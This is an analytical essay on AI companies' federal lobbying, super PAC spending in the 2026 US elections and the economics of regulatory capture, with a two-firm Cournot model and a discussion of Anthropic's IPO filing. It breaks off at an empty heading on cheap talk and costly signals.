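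In the third quarter of 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million on federal lobbying, while Anthropic, which had registered to lobby that year, spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later, Meta still spent the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The table gives the sums from the federal filings in millions of dollars.

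| Company | Q3 2023 or nearest | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.9 (Q3 2026) |
| Google (Alphabet) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 (Q2 2026) |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 (Q2 2026) |
| Nvidia | 0.64 (all of 2024) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.15 (Q3 2026) |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | over 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.11 (Q3 2026) |
| OpenAI | 0.26 (Q4 2023) | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.53 (Q3 2026) |

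Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and those for the first quarter of 2026 from the Tech Oversight Project (2026). The second-quarter totals for Google and Microsoft are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). OpenAI's figures for 2023 and 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial compilation of filings.

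Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at first spent very little on lobbying, but their spending has grown much faster than that of the older technology companies. Nvidia spent $640,000 in all of 2024 and $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae. Anthropic and OpenAI together still spend less than Meta. Google's increase may be partly due to different ways of counting. Issue One put Alphabet's lobbying for 2025 at $16.62 million, according to Raw Story, whereas *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $13.10 million. Issue One found that the six companies together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, of whom 111 worked for Alphabet and 86 for Meta.

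These totals cover much more than AI safety. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists AI legislation and oversight, but also chip export controls, military procurement, energy for data centres, health care and children's online safety. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on copyright and the oversight of frontier models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). OpenAI also sought antitrust protection for companies that share information, a narrower form of the waiver that Amodei's plan for coordinated pacing would need. A company that lists a bill does not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed it, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

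The filings also leave out several ways of influencing policy:

- Lobbying of state governments. Companies report this to the states, so the federal totals for OpenAI and Anthropic do not include their work on SB 53 or the RAISE Act.
- Grants to think tanks and universities, such as Google.org's funding of research on compatible AI rules.
- Advertising aimed at the public.

Nvidia's lobbying totals are not strictly comparable with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code that includes state lobbying and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the narrower definition in the federal lobbying law. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, but their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes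 the difference to accounting methods. POGO may also have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which could count some money twice.

### Three networks of election committees

Anthropic and OpenAI each spend a few million dollars a year on lobbying, but a super PAC can spend that much on a single race. Three political networks that received money from AI companies, their executives or their investors took part in the 2026 elections.

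| Network | What it wants | Main donors | Money received | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Over $140 million by April 2026 | At least $54 million |
| Meta's four committees | State politicians friendly to AI | Meta | $65 million, of which $25 million went back to Meta | At most $40 million of that sum |
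| Public First | Stricter oversight of AI | Anthropic ($40 million) | $80 million | Over $63 million |

#### Leading the Future

Investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces its design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Under this design, a group raises a very large fund, spends some of it against a few opponents as a warning to the rest, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors.

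The network announced that it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million of this to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). By April 2026 the network's total had passed $140 million, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million.

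The Brockmans' donation was personal, but it fit poorly with OpenAI's call on September 9 for mandatory national regulation. Brockman, the company's president, was one of the largest donors to a super PAC that opposed strict rules. He then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that he told staff the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction.

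#### Meta's committees

Meta concentrated on state politics. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports that the company gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can operate in several states, and $20 million to a committee for California. Two other committees supported Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributes the choice to Meta's worry about laws that differ from state to state and to the low cost of state races.

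The American Technology Excellence Project refunded Meta $22 million in July and August 2026, and the California committee refunded it $3 million in August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and gave no reason for them.

#### Public First

Public First supports candidates of both parties who want more government oversight of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Anthropic later gave the group another $20 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that the company had provided half of the $80 million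 the group had raised. In July, the group started a $15 million project to win over conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

Each Anthropic employee can also give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, which the company set up in April. Unlike a super PAC, AnthroPAC may donate directly to candidates, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains.

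Public First, which favors regulation, spent more on the election than Leading the Future, which opposes it. This does not support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which he made to POGO. Both groups spent much less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election, and Fairshake, which spent $166 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

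### What the advertisements talked about

Leading the Future told Fox News that it planned to use television, streaming, direct mail and text messages so that its candidates would be "defined early" (*Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, 2026). Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. A super PAC that wants a friendly legislator can campaign on whatever moves voters in the district, such as loyalty to Trump in a Republican primary. NDTV Profit reported that many of the candidates Leading the Future supported had little record on AI.

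Voters who saw such an advertisement therefore learned little about the policy its donors wanted, and no one can infer from the result of the race whether voters agreed with it.

### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary would in practice decide the election. Leading the Future made Bores its first major target. Think Big spent over $8 million against him, and some of its advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

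In February Bores thought the attacks were helping him. He told CNN that constituents had contacted him to say they had never heard of him before the super PAC's text messages (Common Dreams, *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates*, 2026). Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him, but he lost and blamed AI "oligarchs".

Bores's loss is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money defeated him, although the group can count the result as a success. He had several rivals, whom voters may have preferred for reasons unrelated to AI. He also had more outside money on his side than against him, so the race could just as well show that Public First's spending failed. Nobody can observe how he would have done if neither network had been involved. Part of the campaign against him was about Palantir, so his defeat does not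 show what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

The race may matter more for what other legislators conclude from it. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". A state legislator considering sponsoring a strict AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising in the next campaign, but also that $15 million might arrive from the other side.

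Candidates backed by Public First still criticised Anthropic. In October both Bores and Scott Wiener, who was then running for Congress in California, called the company's leaked draft bill too weak. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### The November results

Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported and 10 of the 17 that Public First supported, according to NDTV Profit, though two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when it reported the results. Public First's winning candidates included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

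Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its better record does not show that its money was more effective. The two networks together spent $52.6 million on such seats, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Truthout. They also did most of their work before the autumn. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited by HR NEWS.

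Spending on a candidate in a safe seat may still buy goodwill from someone who will help write the rules. Leading the Future supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his California primary in June, and in July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws on frontier AI. But the group told Fox News that it was backing "proven legislative champions", so it probably chose Obernolte because it already liked his views.

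In the general election, the network's largest effort was to support the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million supporting her, and she lost with 46.5% of the vote. Two Republican House candidates whom American Mission supported, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost.

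Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is an exaggeration, since most of Leading the Future's candidates won. Graham might have lost even without any money from the AI industry, since Democrats did very well across the country and Republicans with Public First's support lost too.

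### When the money becomes the issue

Few voters read a company's policy proposals, but once a company or its president pays for a campaign, opponents can tell voters who the donor is and what the donor wants from Congress. The debate then shifts from whether a federal standard is sensible to whether a candidate is beholden to the AI industry. After Brockman's message became public, for example, Representative Greg Casar urged Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires and said that progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "toxic", according to Truthout.

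Public First faces the same problem. Its opponents can say that a vote for stricter rules is what Anthropic paid for, even when the candidate supported such rules long before the company donated.

Several Democrats campaigned successfully against the technology industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, where many data centres are being built, appealed to voters who were uneasy about the construction and defeated sitting Republicans. Bores told the three writers that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign".

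Some evidence suggests that the spending itself provoked a reaction. Bores's constituents noticed the text messages, though he had an interest in presenting the attacks as a failure, and he lost. Brockman stopped giving because of what he described as a distraction among OpenAI's staff, not because of a change among voters. Leading the Future had lost donors and was retreating by late October, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). This suggests that the donors had come to see the spending as a liability, whether or not voters had punished anyone for it.

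The exit polls are harder to interpret. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported, and 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. HR NEWS notes, however, that polls before the election had found that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Someone angry about an electricity bill or a new data centre could have given the same answers in the exit polls without having heard of a super PAC. To isolate the effect of the spending, researchers would have to show voters the same advertisement with and without the name of the company or executive behind it.

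## Whether the companies would profit from the rules they ask for

Whether a company would profit from the laws it wants depends on the law, although people who object to its campaign spending often assume that it would. A rule that raises a company's costs can still increase its profits if it raises competitors' costs by enough more, or if it keeps new competitors out. Economists have worked out when this happens, and their conditions fit some AI proposals much better than others.

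### Where the suspicion comes from

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of the suspicion that companies seek regulation for their own benefit in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can compel and forbid, which companies cannot do, so industries try to use that power. Stigler thought an industry might want four things from government: money, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that affect substitutes and complementary products, and price-fixing. A few companies that each gain a lot have a strong reason to organise, while members of the public each lose a little and may not notice.

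Capture is sometimes corruption. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling, whose staff accepted gifts and in some cases illegal payments from oil companies. The government abolished the agency after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. But *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that capture often happens without corruption, because companies know more than their regulators and people move between jobs at the two.

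Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such laws often have sincere supporters as well. Baptists wanted alcohol sales banned on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could please the bootleggers while repeating the Baptists' arguments. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves the developers as the bootleggers. Yandle was explaining who supports a law and why, not judging whether the Baptists were right.

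Also in 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory of raising rivals' costs in a paper of that name. Unlike selling at a loss to ruin a competitor, raising rivals' costs can be profitable without the company losing money first or the competitor closing. Regulation is one way to raise those costs, and American competition law generally does not punish a company for lobbying for it.

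### When a rule raises a company's profit

The simplest version has two firms that sell the same service. Each chooses how much to supply, taking the other's output as given, which economists call a Cournot market. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the firms' combined output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b measures how quickly the price falls as output grows. If firm 1 supplies q₁ at a cost of c₁ per unit, and firm 2 supplies q₂ at c₂, firm 1's profit is

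π₁ = (a − bq₁ − bq₂ − c₁)q₁

Firm 1 expands until a little more output would add nothing to its profit. At that point

a − 2bq₁ − bq₂ − c₁ = 0

The same equation holds for firm 2 with the numbers exchanged, and solving the two together gives

q₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3b

At this output firm 1 earns bq₁ on each unit, so its total profit is bq₁², or

π₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9b

If a new rule adds t₁ to firm 1's cost per unit and t₂ to firm 2's, the expression in brackets changes by t₂ − 2t₁. As long as both firms stay in the market, firm 1 gains only if the rule raises its competitor's cost per unit by more than twice as much as its own. Kennard's model of climate policy contains the same factor of two.

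The table shows the results when a is 100, b is 1 and both firms start with a cost of 40.

| Rule | Added cost, firm 1 | Added cost, firm 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 60.0 |
| Much harder on firm 2 | 2 | 6 | 427 | 278 | 62.7 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 374 | 374 | 61.3 |
| Firm 2 exempt | 2 | 0 | 348 | 427 | 60.7 |

Firm 1 earns 27 more under the rule that is much harder on its competitor and 52 less under the one that exempts its competitor. A rule that burdens both firms equally hurts both.

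The factor of two applies only when there are two firms. With n firms, the average competitor's added cost must be more than n/(n − 1) times firm 1's for firm 1 to profit. With five firms, that means more than 25% higher. The market for frontier models has several sellers, so a modest difference in compliance costs could make a rule profitable for one of them. But their services differ in quality, and the companies compete by improving them as well as by adding capacity, so the ratio is only a guide.

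### Fixed costs and new competitors

Many compliance costs, such as writing a safety framework or hiring an evaluator, are about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. These fixed costs do not change how much existing firms supply, so they reduce those firms' profits. Existing firms gain only if the costs keep other firms out of the market.

In the same example, a third firm with a cost of 40 would reduce each firm's profit from 400 to 225. If building the service costs 200, the newcomer enters and makes 25. If a law also costs every firm 30, the newcomer would have to spend 230 to earn 225, so it stays out. The two existing firms then keep 370 each after paying for compliance, which is more than the 225 they would make with a third competitor and no law, although the law treats everyone alike. If the law exempts the newcomer, it enters, and the existing firms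 make 195 each.

How much this matters in AI depends on how expensive it already is to enter the market. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone at the lowest cost, because training is so expensive and serving another customer so cheap. The cost of a safety report is unlikely to deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Compliance costs are more likely to stop smaller developers, who build cheaper models and compete hard with one another.

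### Six proposals

| Proposal | Who pays | Who may gain commercially | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties that exempt small developers | Frontier developers | Exempt companies, and large ones that already comply | What compliance costs each developer |
| Licences for powerful models | Every developer above the threshold, newcomers most | Companies that get the first licences | Where the threshold would be, and whether a large company could be refused |
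| Approval before release | The company with a new model ready, and its customers | Competitors that catch up during the review | How long reviews would take |
| Limits on open-weight models | Their developers and users | Companies that sell access to closed models | Whether safeguards can be made to survive release |
| Chip export controls | Nvidia and Chinese developers | American developers | How soon China could replace the chips |
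| Antitrust exemption for safety work | Customers, if companies also restrict supply | All participating companies | How far the agreements would go |

#### Exemptions for small developers

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that mainly wanted to keep start-ups out would not ask lawmakers to exempt them, so size thresholds are good evidence against that version of the capture argument. But they don't show whether a developer gains at the expense of other large ones. Anthropic already had a safety policy and tested its models, so SB 53 added little to its costs, while a large competitor that had done less would have had to spend more to comply. No developer has published its compliance costs in enough detail to show how large the difference is.

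A law can also take away a careful company's advantage. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that business customers want models that are easy to control and understand. If Anthropic already wins customers by offering such models, it loses some of its appeal when a law makes its competitors offer them too.

Ball points out that a threshold fixed at today's frontier will eventually cover many ordinary models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Anthropic's June framework partly does this, because it covers only developers that meet a financial test as well as a computing one.

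Even so, an exemption helps competitors start more than it helps them grow, because a company that passes the financial threshold has to start paying the full cost of compliance at once. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the same cost would be about 0.015% of its annual revenue.

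#### Licences and approval before release

OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. A newcomer above the threshold would need an official's permission as well as money, and the officials would probably have based their idea of a safe developer on the companies they licensed first. By 2025, OpenAI had stopped asking for a licensing agency. That is some evidence against the view that licensing was its main route to profit, although OpenAI may have stopped only because it concluded that the Trump administration would never agree.

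Requiring approval for each model has a different effect, because a delay hurts the leading company most. If reviewers hold its new model for three months, it loses three months of sales while its competitors catch up. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing before release would therefore cost Anthropic most when its models were the best available. The leading company could still benefit if reviewers came to approve familiar companies' models quickly and took longer over everyone else's.

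#### Open-weight models

A rule can make open-weight models very hard to release without mentioning them. Ball notes that their developers often cannot monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. A law that required every developer to monitor misuse, or to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, would look neutral, but a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply and one that had published the weights could not. Closed developers would gain because free or cheap open models compete with what they sell.

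The same feature creates the danger. If nobody can recall a model after its release, a regulator has good reason to examine it more carefully beforehand. Vipra and Korinek also found that open-source models reduce concentration but create risks of misuse. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their additional risks, but that this could change with more capable models. OpenAI and Google have also released some open-weight models, so the companies cannot be neatly divided into open and closed developers.

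#### Export controls and antitrust

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that the United States should restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that democracies keep their lead in powerful AI. Such restrictions would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Nvidia bears much of the cost, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure that encourages China to make its own chips. If he is right, any commercial gain for American developers may be short-lived. Although the two companies disagree about the controls, Nvidia was among the investors who bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately as Anthropic went public, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

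An antitrust exemption is the proposal closest to price-fixing. In the two-firm example, the firms could earn 450 each instead of 400 if they agreed to supply less, and customers would pay 70 instead of 60. An agreement to share safety test results would not have this effect. An agreement to delay new models might, because customers would wait longer for better products and the companies could spend less on competing.

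Amodei's pacing plan needs an exemption for agreements on delay, while OpenAI has sought one for sharing information. Ball suggests that a government or private body could pass safety information between developers, which would reduce competitors' need to contact each other directly. A regulator could also set the pace, in which case companies would still benefit from a slower race but would not meet to decide how slow it should be.

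### The capture argument and the companies' reply

David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation against Altman, Amodei and Hassabis two years earlier, warning that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, made a related complaint in 2023, when he told the Guardian that doomsday scenarios could divert politicians from more immediate harms.

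Their case holds even if the companies are sincere. Lawmakers who are worried about AI but know little about it turn to the leading developers for help. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that established companies often write the regulation as a result. These companies recommend what they already do. Complying with the law then requires a large safety team, closed models and money for evaluators, and the regulator deals mostly with companies that have them. Exemptions protect start-ups only while they are small. Later amendments make the rules longer, and each one suits the companies that had staff to comment on it.

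The companies' choice of bills gives this argument some support. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047 with its endorsement of the much weaker SB 53. The comparison omits Anthropic's later view that the amended SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm. Still, Anthropic fully supported only the bill that was cheaper to comply with. It has since supported compulsory audits in Illinois, which is harder to explain as a preference for cheap rules.

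Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups, because they are among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. The first argument is persuasive for start-ups that build products on Claude. It is less persuasive for those that train competing models, since Anthropic would sell more if they failed. For them the exemption is the better argument, at least until they no longer qualify for it.

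Several critics have interests of their own. LeCun's employer published open-weight models, and Cohere competes with larger developers. The essay *reverse regulatory capture*, on the forum LessWrong, recommends being equally sceptical of companies that lobby for rules and companies that lobby against them, because an accusation of capture can also help a company that wants no rules. The same scepticism applies to support for a weaker federal law that would replace many state laws, because it would save every large developer money, including any that call themselves safety companies.

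#### Metcalf on safety regulation

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is susceptible to capture, which he describes as organisations using rules to enrich themselves unjustly. On this definition, a company that earns more because a law stops its competitors from selling something dangerous is not engaged in capture. The same is true on Wei and colleagues' definition, under which the policy must go against the public interest. To show capture, a critic therefore has to show what is wrong with the rule as well as who profits from it.

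Metcalf also criticizes regulatory markets, which some researchers see as a way to keep up with fast-moving technology. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed them in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would set goals and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Clark and Hadfield wanted private investment in better methods of regulation, because public bodies work slowly and have little money to develop them.

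The obvious weakness is that the private regulators earn their income from the companies they oversee, so a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. The government can revoke the licence of a regulator that is too lenient, but recognising the problem takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from private regulators. Ball's plan for private certification and the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's leaked bill raise the same difficulty, though Ball's includes government supervision. Metcalf's argument is a reason to examine such designs closely, but it cannot establish that any particular AI law has been captured, since a law can be susceptible to capture without being captured.

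### Why a private gain does not settle whether a rule is good

The two-firm example also shows a rule's total cost. When the rule adds 2 to firm 1's cost and 6 to firm 2's, firm 1 gains 27, firm 2 loses 122, and customers lose 103 because they pay more and buy less, for a total loss of 198. The rule is worth that loss if it prevents accidents that would have cost the public 500, but not if it prevents only 50 worth of harm. The firm that asked for the rule makes money in both cases.

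A company's support for a rule that hurts its own profits also doesn't prove that the rule is worthwhile. When firm 2 is exempt, firm 1 loses 52 and the rule costs society about 51 in total. If the rule prevents only 30 worth of harm, society is still worse off.

Profit and public benefit went together in the treaty that protected the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying it, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The company could expect to sell substitutes, but the limits were still necessary, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

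In AI, a company might also gain from a rule because it ends a race that hurts everybody. Suppose each developer would prefer to spend another month on testing but fears losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. A rule that makes them all wait can leave them all better off. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes this case for regulation where competition has weakened the incentive to invest in safety, but warns that a badly designed rule can discourage innovation and increase risk. Companies may also move to another country to escape a national rule.

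*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard for one or both. In the model, a weak standard for only the company that adapts the system can leave the system less safe than it would have been without regulation. A suitable standard for both companies lets them commit to investing in safety, and can improve safety and performance.

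OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted the EU's AI Act to place the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to risky purposes. That would have saved the developers money, and in the model it is the arrangement most likely to backfire if the duties are weak. A rule that also binds the developers may be better for the public, even if some of them profit from it. The model assumes strict penalties and a regulator that can choose the right standard, and neither is certain in practice.

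A legislator can therefore use the capture argument to improve a bill without treating it as a reason to vote no. If a company would gain because small competitors cannot afford the paperwork, the bill can exempt them or have the government pay for evaluations. If closed developers would gain from a rule about withdrawing models, the legislator can ask whether equally capable open-weight models are dangerous enough to need it. A company that wants the safety benefit should be able to accept such changes.

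### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document an American company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It filed the document publicly on October 26, and trading began on November 19. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

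#### Who controls the company and what it owes

Outside shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic's policy positions. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, a special class of share lets the founders run the company more or less indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission. An investor who dislikes Amodei's views on regulation can sell the shares but is unlikely to remove him.

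Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, which was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times. Many employees hold shares too. They all had a stake in the company's success before it went public, but now anyone can see each day how news affects the value of that stake. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts will complain if OpenAI releases a more powerful model while Anthropic is being careful.

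Anthropic's contracts may put it under more pressure than its shareholders do. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion in total commitments over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

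Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but the company must pay for much of its computing power whether or not anyone uses it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that, as a result, slower growth than it expects could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. The company is in no immediate danger, since Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. He attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting revaluation of notes that have in effect already become shares.

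These commitments make some rules much more expensive for Anthropic than others. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month from December. Publishing a safety framework costs almost nothing by comparison, but a law that slowed the company's growth could cost billions. During the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, Anthropic could still sell the new model and use the computers for customers or safety research, but it would have to delay using the model to build the next one. According to Mowshowitz, the filing presents this kind of self-improvement as central to the business, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

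Anthropic also told investors that it would not slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing the company to embedded evaluators, while the rest of Amodei's pacing plan depends on the whole industry. The two-firm example shows why a company might take this position without hoping to profit. Firm 1 earns 348 if it alone accepts the extra cost of 2, and 374 if both firms do. Its profit falls either way, but much less under a common rule. A company that wants more safety would therefore be expected to prefer rules that bind everyone, and so would one that wants to limit its losses.

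#### What the filing discloses about regulation

In its IPO filing, Anthropic treats regulation mainly as a threat. It said that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also warned that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). According to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), the consequences Anthropic described include investigations, stricter enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Even so, Anthropic expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking publicly about AI policy.

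Anthropic has told investors that its advocacy could cost them money, which is some evidence against the idea that the advocacy is simply a way to make money. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies list every danger they can think of in the risk section of a filing, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, on how common such long lists are. The section also covers only what could hurt the business, so a rule that helped Anthropic against its competitors would not belong there.

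The political risk also comes from issues other than safety. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* points to opposition to data centres and worry about jobs among voters of both parties. Anthropic has no obvious way to profit from laws on these issues, which could limit its growth without addressing the risks it emphasises.

After the listing, Anthropic has more reason to prefer rules about disclosure and testing to rules about speed. Its public position has not shifted that way so far. Amodei published his five principles, including the compulsory wait, eleven days after trading began. But a proposal carries little risk for the company while Congress is unlikely to pass it, so the incentive will matter most if a bill with a real speed limit comes close to a vote.

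## When a company's warning counts as evidence

A rule requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one could cost Anthropic billions. Amodei's warnings about self-improving AI therefore deserve more weight than they would if his company stood to profit from the rule. How much more weight they deserve depends on what the company would have said if there were no danger, and on whether it has done anything that only a worried company would do.

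### Cheap talk and costly signals

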